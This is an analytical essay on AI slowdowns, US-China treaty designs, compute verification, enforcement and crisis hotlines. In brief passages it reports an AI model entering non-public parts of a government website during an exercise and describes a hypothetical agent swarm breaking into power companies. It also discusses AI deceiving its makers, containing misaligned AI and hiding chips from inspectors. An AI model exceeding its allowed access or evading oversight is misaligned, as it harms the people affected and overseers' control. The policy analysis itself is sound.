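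A short slowdown can still be worthwhile. The people Anthropic moved to safety work may make its next model better aligned or harder to steal, and neither benefit depends on when superintelligence arrives. The slowdown also lets companies practise slowing down before they have to do it in an emergency.

### China as a reason and as an excuse

Amodei's November essay is firmer about slowing down than the September one, but it takes the same view of China. He calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety without loosening export controls, and he endorsed three bills to tighten the controls on chips. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's answer to people who say that China makes any slowdown too dangerous is that the United States has other ways to hold China back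 and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland objects that the essay hardly discusses international coordination and seems to assume that the United States can make the risk very small by slowing down at home. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Lifland would therefore negotiate while both sides still have something to lose, whereas Aschenbrenner would wait to make an offer until victory was certain.

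Amodei is in an awkward position because some critics accuse AI companies of using China as an excuse to avoid restraint. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) argues that government and big technology companies use fear of China to persuade the public to support building more AI. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, made a similar case in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026). He isn't neutral either, since he sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules. Alexander, who wants the United States to win, complains that industry leaders talk about beating China when they want to avoid regulation, then sell China advanced technology when that is profitable.

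In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) makes the opposite charge, that the companies are taking China too lightly. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that would protect them from competitors.

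Sacks has a point, since Anthropic did delay its model without asking anybody. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of AI companies said that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. A law that binds all American companies removes this pressure between them but leaves the pressure between countries.

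A company's motives are hard to judge from policies that would benefit it whatever those motives were. Anthropic's support for chip controls fits a sincere fear of China, but the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has no chip sales to lose. Its delay is somewhat better evidence of sincerity because the company gives something up by delaying. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. That is also somewhat better evidence, although the companies risk little by asking when Congress may not act.

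The longer a safety rule would delay the United States, the stronger the objection that China would catch up. This is a serious objection to a year-long halt by the United States alone, because the latest comparisons of released models put the American lead well under a year. It is a reasonable objection to a 90-day wait for every new model, at least until there are better estimates of how quickly Chinese companies would catch up. It is a very weak objection to safety tests that would delay the United States by a few days.

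## Agreeing on limits and enforcing them

If China slowed down too, it couldn't catch up during an American slowdown. Slowing down together would take an agreement between two governments that expect each other to cheat. A mere promise to slow down would be useless, because neither could tell whether the other was keeping it. The agreement would have to define what it limits, who inspects, what happens after a breach and when the limits end.

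### Three designs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), better known as Plan A, presents a scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States makes only good decisions, every other country behaves as it naturally would, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

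William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, published *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* with the research group Forethought in January 2026. He described it as a work in progress he didn't plan to take further.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and research that makes AI more capable | Where chips may go, and how capable AI may be, with a ceiling that rises over time | All frontier AI development, for one month |
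| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | The United States and China together | An expert panel starts the pause; Washington probably has the most say over the treaties that follow |
| Who inspects | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors on site | Each country's auditors, in the other's data centres and chip factories | Not specified |
| After a breach | Questions, inspections and sanctions, with force as a last resort | The other side finds out, and can reach the cheater's newest computers | A country that doesn't pause can't attend; the convention may agree on more |
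| When limits lift | When the dangers are under control, with no set date | In steps, with superintelligence around 2040 | After a month, unless the convention extends the pause |

MacAskill's design requires the most goodwill. The United States would have to pause just when continuing might bring it enormous power, and other countries would have to trust it to honour treaties it might soon be strong enough to ignore. He replies that a pause would make theft, supply cut-offs and attacks by rivals less likely, and that leaders may fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own positions. His plan also assumes that the front-runner is more than a month ahead and that the explosion takes months or years, since one that took days could be over before the delegates arrived.

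Plan A is supposed to be "trustless", meaning that each side gains from the deal even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the two countries would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, though this is true of any arms control treaty. His better objection is that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a country a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change.

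China has a fairly clear reason to sign because, as Alexander points out, it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would be giving up a lead, and whether that makes sense depends on what its leaders believe about AI. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines: that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, that superintelligence will escape control and probably destroy humanity, and that AI will replace many workers without changing the world order. Only the second gives the leading country a strong reason to accept a halt. A president who believes the first will want to keep going, and one who believes the third will think a halt sacrifices a lot without preventing anything.

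### What the limits would cover

Nobody can reliably predict what a new AI system will be able to do before it exists, so Scher and colleagues limit the computation that goes into training it. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
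- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

These limits are deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Developers could still run older models that exceed the limit, but couldn't train them much further. Safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles could get exemptions.

The treaty would also require governments to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could do legal training but would be too slow for much else.

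The most intrusive clause bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training across hidden sites, or improve AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress, because better algorithms can make up for less compute.

Plan A gives people much more to look forward to. Companies keep training better models in monitored data centres, and both governments raise the ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. But someone has to decide when to raise it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, criticises Plan A for describing in detail how governments would see each other's computing but giving no procedure for making decisions. MIRI's draft requires both governments to agree to any lasting change. If they deadlock, the existing limits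 remain, whereas a deadlock over the ceiling in Plan A could end the deal.

### How long limits can last

Better algorithms steadily weaken any limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit in December 2026 could achieve about what 4 × 10^24 FLOP achieved in August 2025. After three years of such progress, 16 unmonitored H100s could do in 27 days what would have taken them two years at the start.

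The research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from undermining the limits on computation. At the historical pace, algorithms become 27 times more efficient in three years. The same improvement would take six years at half that pace and 30 years at a tenth of it. A treaty meant to last for decades therefore has to stop nearly all progress in algorithms, including sudden jumps. For example, the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The coalition could instead keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

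Their draft concentrates on training because the AI systems of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Now that AI is helping to build its successors, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would make enforcement harder in this way.

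Plan A doesn't expect limits to last, and Alexander gives several reasons. One is that treaties collapse. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also hide some chips and slowly build a dangerous AI with them. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to build one. He therefore wants the two countries in the AI deal to get what they need from it within a decade or two.

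In Plan A they do this by pausing in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the greatest human experts. Huge numbers of copies then work on alignment for several years inside data centres designed to contain them even if they are misaligned. Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI to solve alignment, because an AI clever enough to do so may already be too dangerous to use.

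Plan A's schedule could force governments to trust AI before they have good reason to, while MIRI's open-ended halt would have to outlast most arms control treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and has 191 parties, but it allowed the five recognised nuclear powers to keep their nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the strongest countries most.

Some readers of Plan A wanted it to stop researchers from sharing discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter measures if governments would support them. Another commenter argued that if American and Chinese officials were the only people who knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, each government could build it secretly and the other would have no way to find out.

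### Checking for cheating

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that governments may not sign an agreement unless they can check compliance. AI inspectors could copy a method used by nuclear inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it, check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

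The AI version would start with a register of data centres. Big ones are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any site with at least 10,000 H100s, but they aren't sure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find.

Sales records would help to find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. If China had a million H100s and hid the other 1.5%, it could divide those 15,000 chips among 15 sites of 1,000. In 12 days, each site could exceed MIRI's proposed legal limit for a training run. The AI Futures Project thinks China would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from hidden chips, because building superintelligence takes far more than one training run. Plan A depends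 heavily on this estimate, and there is no past case to test it against.

New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, but they would also need access to China's own factories. The smuggling of Nvidia chips shows how many can go missing when the buyer's government doesn't help.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. One simple method is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training requires them to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more ambitious design, in which devices on the network record what the chips process. The operator keeps the records and gives inspectors only a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which would reveal any later alteration. Inspectors then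 pick records at random, and a secure computer repeats the work and reports only whether it matches. If an operator misreported 1% of its workloads, inspectors who checked 500 would have a 99.3% chance of picking at least one false report, though these checks would not detect work on undeclared chips.

Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. Alexander says it could be ready in one to two years, while Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for good security mechanisms built into chips. Until then, governments would have to rely on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors can get into the data centres.

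Monitoring and talking to technical staff is also the best hope of finding secret projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Foreign inspectors could interview such people, notice when they changed jobs and offer asylum to whistleblowers. This would probably expose a large secret project, but it might miss a handful of researchers with ordinary computers and a new idea.

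#### The secrets that inspection exposes

Under MIRI's draft, a company that wants to do a medium-sized training run must show inspectors all its code and data. The draft promises to protect trade secrets, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. A French company might reasonably worry about those governments reading its code. Random checks of encrypted records would expose much less, which is a good reason to fund that technology before anyone negotiates a treaty.

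Military data centres are harder to inspect. An intelligence agency may have far more than 16 H100s and good reasons to keep foreigners away from them. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, but a government would most want to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

An attacker could use a register of data centres as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a country is less likely to cheat if others can quickly disable its chips. A government that already feared a preventive attack would find it less reassuring.

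Some critics of Plan A called chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia". Alexander rejects this charge in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The tracking would affect few individuals, since hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. MIRI's plan to monitor what researchers work on is a more serious threat to freedom.

### When a state refuses or cheats

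Under MIRI's draft treaty, if one country suspects another of breaking the rules, the accused government has five days to explain. If the answer isn't good enough, the council that runs the treaty can order an inspection, and the accused must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a breach, it can call for sanctions or make the country give up chips.

This procedure works much better against small countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. The council starts with only those two as members and can order an inspection only if both agree, so either could block an inspection of itself or a finding that it had cheated. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, but a government that was convinced of a breach and couldn't get an inspection would be left with sanctions or force.

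The draft allows any member to use force as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has signed. Permitted actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker must publicly explain its actions, stop when the danger ends and not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Members promise not to retaliate, but the promise doesn't bind countries that never signed, which are among the most likely targets.

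#### What Yudkowsky proposed

The best-known argument for such force is a March 2023 Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He called for a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

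Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes or for violence in general. Yudkowsky later clarified that he hadn't proposed using nuclear weapons first, or using them on data centres. He meant that governments should be prepared to make conventional strikes even if the target might respond with nuclear weapons, which means accepting some risk of nuclear war. He also distinguished lawful force by states enforcing a treaty from violence by individuals, which he opposed.

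Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept this position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They proposed a treaty that would ban owning more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. They argued that if a country insisted on building a dangerous data centre, other governments should try diplomacy first and make clear that they feared for their own lives. If that failed, those governments should be willing to sabotage or bomb it, even under threat of nuclear retaliation, because a data centre could kill more people than nuclear weapons.

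#### Could enforcement be worse than the danger?

The obvious objection is that bombing a nuclear power could start the war that a treaty should help to avoid. Suppose a secret project in such a country has a 10% chance of producing superintelligence. Bombing it would end that danger but create a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion people, or 100 million expected deaths. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill all eight billion people, as Yudkowsky believes, leaving the project alone would mean about 800 million expected deaths, so the strike would be justified. If superintelligence has only a 10% chance of killing everyone, that figure falls to 80 million, and the strike would do more harm than good.

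Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments want a treaty. Even if that is right, the example shows that a 10% chance isn't always enough to justify enforcing a treaty against a nuclear power. The example also overstates the benefit of the strike, which would probably only delay the project. Longtermists who expect humanity to recover from a nuclear war could still favour bombing at 10%, which is one of the most alarming conclusions of their way of counting.

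Supporters of enforcement reply that governments seldom defy a rule they believe will be enforced. If every country knew that a forbidden data centre would be destroyed, few would waste money on one. Scher and colleagues made their clause on force explicit partly for this reason. A published rule backed by inspections should also be safer than MAIM's threats of sabotage without a treaty.

The precedents they cite are less encouraging. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s until the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998. Iran kept enriching uranium through sanctions, a cyberattack that wrecked many of its centrifuges and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons. These cases are all failures, and successful deterrence gets less attention. But the states that were bombed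 had no nuclear weapons, and China does, so the cases give little reason to think that anyone would bomb China or that China would expect it.

The threat of an air strike is meant to stop leaders who think the danger from superintelligence is exaggerated, since leaders who think it would kill everyone don't need a threat to stop them from building it. But leaders who doubt the danger would see an attack on their data centres as an act of war.

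If the United States or China cheats, the realistic penalty is that the other stops complying too. MIRI's draft goes further by requiring a country that leaves to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to imagine either superpower doing this. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, or keeping important data centres in third countries. These would give a country much more to lose by leaving, but a government would have to be very worried about AI to accept them.

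### What rivals have agreed on before

The Baruch Plan, which the United States offered in 1946, resembled Yudkowsky's proposal more than it resembled any later treaty. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect all countries, and no government could veto punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

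The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. It may never have had a chance, since Stalin was already building a bomb.

The treaties that did succeed asked for much less:

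- The test ban of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.
- SALT I, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count from satellites. Neither had to let inspectors in.
- The treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles finally brought in inspectors. For 13 years they could wait outside certain former missile factories and weigh or sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left.
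- START I, in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads and involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

These treaties limited things that both sides could count, and no outside authority could punish either side. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it for decades. Arms control was also slow. SALT I came 26 years after the Baruch Plan, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles came 41 years after it. By then each side had thousands of warheads and could give some up without becoming weak.

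An AI agreement would have some advantages. Chips can be counted, the biggest data centres are visible from space, and MIRI's draft avoids one of Baruch's mistakes by letting both powers keep their vetoes. But no American or Soviet leader ever agreed to give up a weapon they expected to decide who would rule the world. Many officials now talk about AI in those terms, and the United States has far more compute than China. Given this history, a modest first agreement is much more likely than any of the three designs.

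Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, because they also sketch a route in stages. The two countries would begin with joint declarations and research on verification. Later they would exchange the locations of data centres and notify each other before large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The early stages would test whether each side tells the truth about things the other can check, but they wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

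### Where governments stand

Neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted anything like these designs. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for a halt didn't exist, and the two governments have since spent more effort fighting over chips than discussing limits on them. The closest they have come is a 2024 statement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides for no inspectors, and either side could break it without the other knowing.

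Britain is trying to start with principles. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

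The G20 is a sensible place to try, since the United States, China, Russia and India all belong to it, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. None of the four subjects is a limit on chips or training, so the compact would belong in the first stage of MIRI's route at best. Independent checks may be the most useful of the four. If they let foreign experts into large data centres, governments would get some practice at inspection before they needed it for a treaty. But rivals would have little reason to believe the results if each country picked its own auditors.

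## Talks, hotlines and other measures that ease tension

Governments that refuse to limit AI may still agree to talk about it. Dialogues and hotlines appeal to people who worry about both AI and war because they seem to reduce both risks without provoking anybody. Under the break-even rule, a measure that does no harm needs only a tiny benefit to be worthwhile. But dialogues and hotlines might achieve nothing, or have drawbacks that are easy to overlook.

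### Unofficial talks

In a Track II dialogue, people outside government, such as scientists and retired officials, discuss security matters and then report to their own governments. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* argues for funding such talks. Private donors can do little about American policy towards China, but they can fund these meetings. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to a Brookings Institution dialogue on military AI. It gave another €115,000 for talks, organised by the group INHR and a Chinese arms control association, on how AI could make biological and other weapons more dangerous.

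Its theory of change, the chain of steps by which a funder expects an action to produce its result, has seven parts:

1. Participants tell each other how far AI has advanced in their countries and how to check this, so their governments have less reason to assume the worst.
2. Engineers work together on technical problems, such as how to test models.
3. The meetings train experts who can later advise governments or join them.
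4. Some unofficial talks turn into official ones.
5. The talks keep going when a change of leaders interrupts official contact.
6. Busy officials hear about dangers that they would otherwise put off.
7. In a crisis, each side has somebody to call.

The best precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which Joseph Rotblat helped to found after he left the Manhattan Project. Founders Pledge says they led to several treaties, including the test ban of 1963, which slightly overstates their role. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The two governments discussed the idea but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow as well, so the treaty didn't cover underground tests. The scientists gave a useful tool to governments that already wanted a deal. That is a good result for a conference, but nobody knows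 how typical it is, since people seldom write about dialogues that achieved nothing.

One of Founders Pledge's own examples shows that the first step in the theory is weaker than it looks. President Nixon publicly gave up biological weapons, and he meant it. The Soviet Union had accurate information, but it decided the announcement was a trick and kept its own programme going. A retired American official speaking privately might be more convincing than a president speaking publicly, but might equally be less convincing.

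Founders Pledge also argues that more information is generally better, because a government that doesn't know what its rival can do will prepare for the worst case. But in the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness makes rivals less careful if they learn they are nearly level, as American and Chinese developers seem to be. So it is probably safer for participants to exchange safety methods and accounts of accidents than to compare how capable their countries' best models are.

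A dialogue also fails if its participants can't reach anyone who makes decisions. Power in China has become more concentrated around Xi Jinping, and it has become harder for Chinese experts to travel and meet foreigners. It may be difficult to find Chinese participants who have influence and will also say more than the official position. Founders Pledge says that few dialogues include right-of-centre Americans, even though most of the important arms control treaties passed under Republican administrations. Their absence is a serious problem while a Republican is president.

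### Scientists in China and the West

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Founders Pledge has recommended to donors, have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In Venice that September, scientists from the United States, China, Britain, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere called for AI safety authorities. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that governments can verify.

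The dialogues have produced agreement among scientists. Eminent researchers from both countries can describe the danger in the same words, which is some evidence that the obstacle to limits on AI is political. But the dialogues have a poor record of changing what governments do. Neither Washington nor Beijing has made the red lines binding, and developers already use AI to help build its successors. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese Communist Party called for a system to oversee AI safety. The meeting may have influenced that decision, but Chinese officials had other reasons to want such a system, and outsiders can't trace the decision to a dialogue.

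Concordia AI works on the same problem from Beijing. Its founder is Brian Tse, who compared great-power conflict to tobacco in his 2018 talk. The organisation publishes reports in English on Chinese AI safety research and policy, and hosts discussions of AI safety at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI.

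Concordia's reports supply some of the evidence about the Chinese government's attitude to AI risk that the commenters on Clare's 2022 post lacked. But an organisation in Beijing can't publish whatever it likes about the government, and the number of safety papers that Chinese researchers write is weak evidence of what Chinese companies do before they release a model. The effect of Concordia's publications and events on developers is also hard to detect.

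In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which gave foreign governments an official counterpart to talk to. Its purpose is similar to that of other countries' AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing institutions and doesn't regulate companies.

### Hotlines and warnings of incidents

A hotline lets a government ask what is happening before it acts on a guess. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two sides set up a direct line the following year and used it in the Six-Day War of 1967. When American aircraft took off to help the USS Liberty, a ship that Israel had attacked, Washington told Moscow where they were going and why. Without that message, Soviet commanders could easily have mistaken the planes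 for an attack, though nobody knows how they would have responded.

American channels to Beijing have a worse record and tend to fail just when tension is high. In April 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach somebody in authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. In August 2022, China broke off climate talks and suspended several military channels over the Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and it agreed to restore the military channels only in November 2023.

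Beijing leaves hotline calls unanswered to show displeasure. Some Chinese strategists also worry that crisis management makes it safer for the United States to act aggressively near China, which could encourage it to do so. If they are right, a hotline could make each incident less dangerous but incidents more common. Adding another hotline would not solve this, because the problem is whether officials want to answer.

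A warning system for AI incidents would serve a similar purpose. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents, like the OpenAI swarm that alarmed Amodei, broke into Chinese power companies by mistake. The Chinese government would see this as an American cyberattack. If the United States quickly explained that the agents were out of control and how to block them, that might prevent retaliation and help stop the swarm.

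Such a system can fail in several ways:

- Nobody knows what to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send a warning. They also lack a common understanding of how to respond to one.
- The government doesn't know either. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. A government can warn another country about something like that only if the company notices it and reports it promptly.
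- The warning goes to the wrong people. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought it might be an American missile. Officers had activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realised that the rocket was harmless.
- The other side doesn't believe it. A government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose would also like to call it an accident.

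Even so, a hotline costs so little that it would be worth having even if it rarely worked. Suppose, for illustration, that it cut the chance of a major war by 2100 from 45% to 44.9%. If the war would have killed the same share of humanity as World War II, about 240 million people today, the hotline would prevent 240,000 expected deaths. On Clare's figures, it would directly reduce existential risk by only 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 22,500. A hotline probably does little to make AI developers more careful, although a warning system that made companies study and report their accidents might do more.

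### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. A machine that relied only on the sensor data would have reported an attack. This is the main argument for a rule against automated nuclear launch. The United States and China endorsed such a rule in their 2024 statement on human control.

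Neither country can check that the other follows a rule to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, because launch software is secret and easy to change. Each government still has a selfish reason to comply, because it doesn't want a software fault to start a nuclear war. That reason isn't enough for a government that fears a disarming first strike, so the rule is least reliable when the danger is greatest. Protecting a country's forces and leaders better may do more to keep people in charge than another declaration would.

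A human decision can also be a formality if AI analyses the warning data and recommends a response, and a president has six minutes to decide. A stronger rule would also cover the systems leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way, but compliance would be even harder to check.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

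On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks left out chip controls. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

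Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

The two governments seemed to want different things from the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day that article came out, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*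 (2026). The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept calling the forum an AI dialogue.

In a speech in New York in November, Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the plan includes communication about serious incidents but no commitment to slow AI development. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date for that month's session. No public account of the session seems to have appeared by early December, though officials could have talked privately around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

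Trump and Xi met at that summit on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how far, because Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions". The second phrase could exclude most of what an army does. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

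| Measure | What the governments agreed | What they are publicly known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Regular exchanges, with one due in November | Held one exchange during the September trade talks |
| AI incident channel | To set it up | Announced no staff, threshold or procedure for responding |
| Military crisis communications | To sign a memorandum | Had not signed it when the September summit ended |
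| Human control of military AI | Humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Published no definition and no means of checking |

Very few of these measures work so far, and only those that do should count as reductions in risk. But a few months is not long for diplomacy, and governments sometimes don't publicize crisis arrangements.

### Sharing safety research

If an American laboratory finds a way to stop AI from deceiving its makers, Americans are safer if Chinese developers use it too, because an AI that escapes control in China could also harm people elsewhere. Sharing also reduces the work that precautions require, so a developer in a race gives up less speed by taking them.

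But methods for making AI safer often make it more useful as well. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI do what people want, was an important step towards ChatGPT. Even a safety test can reveal too much. A good test of whether a model can help design a virus contains hints about how to design one, and a rival can learn from the results how capable the model is.

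Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons. After the September 11 attacks, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal. It supplied training and equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, but withheld its most advanced electronic locks for warheads, partly because they could reveal how American weapons work. Pakistan worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable its weapons. The two governments still shared a lot, but they were loosely allied, unlike the United States and China.

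Basic protective measures for AI might be methods for reporting accidents, securing models against theft by criminals, and organising tests without revealing the most dangerous questions. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow whom EconoTimes cites, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details. Chinese developers can already learn a lot from published papers and from distillation, so a careful exchange would probably add little to what they know about building powerful AI. The best methods for controlling advanced AI may be both the most valuable to share and the most useful to a competitor, so it would be reasonable to decide separately whether to share each one.

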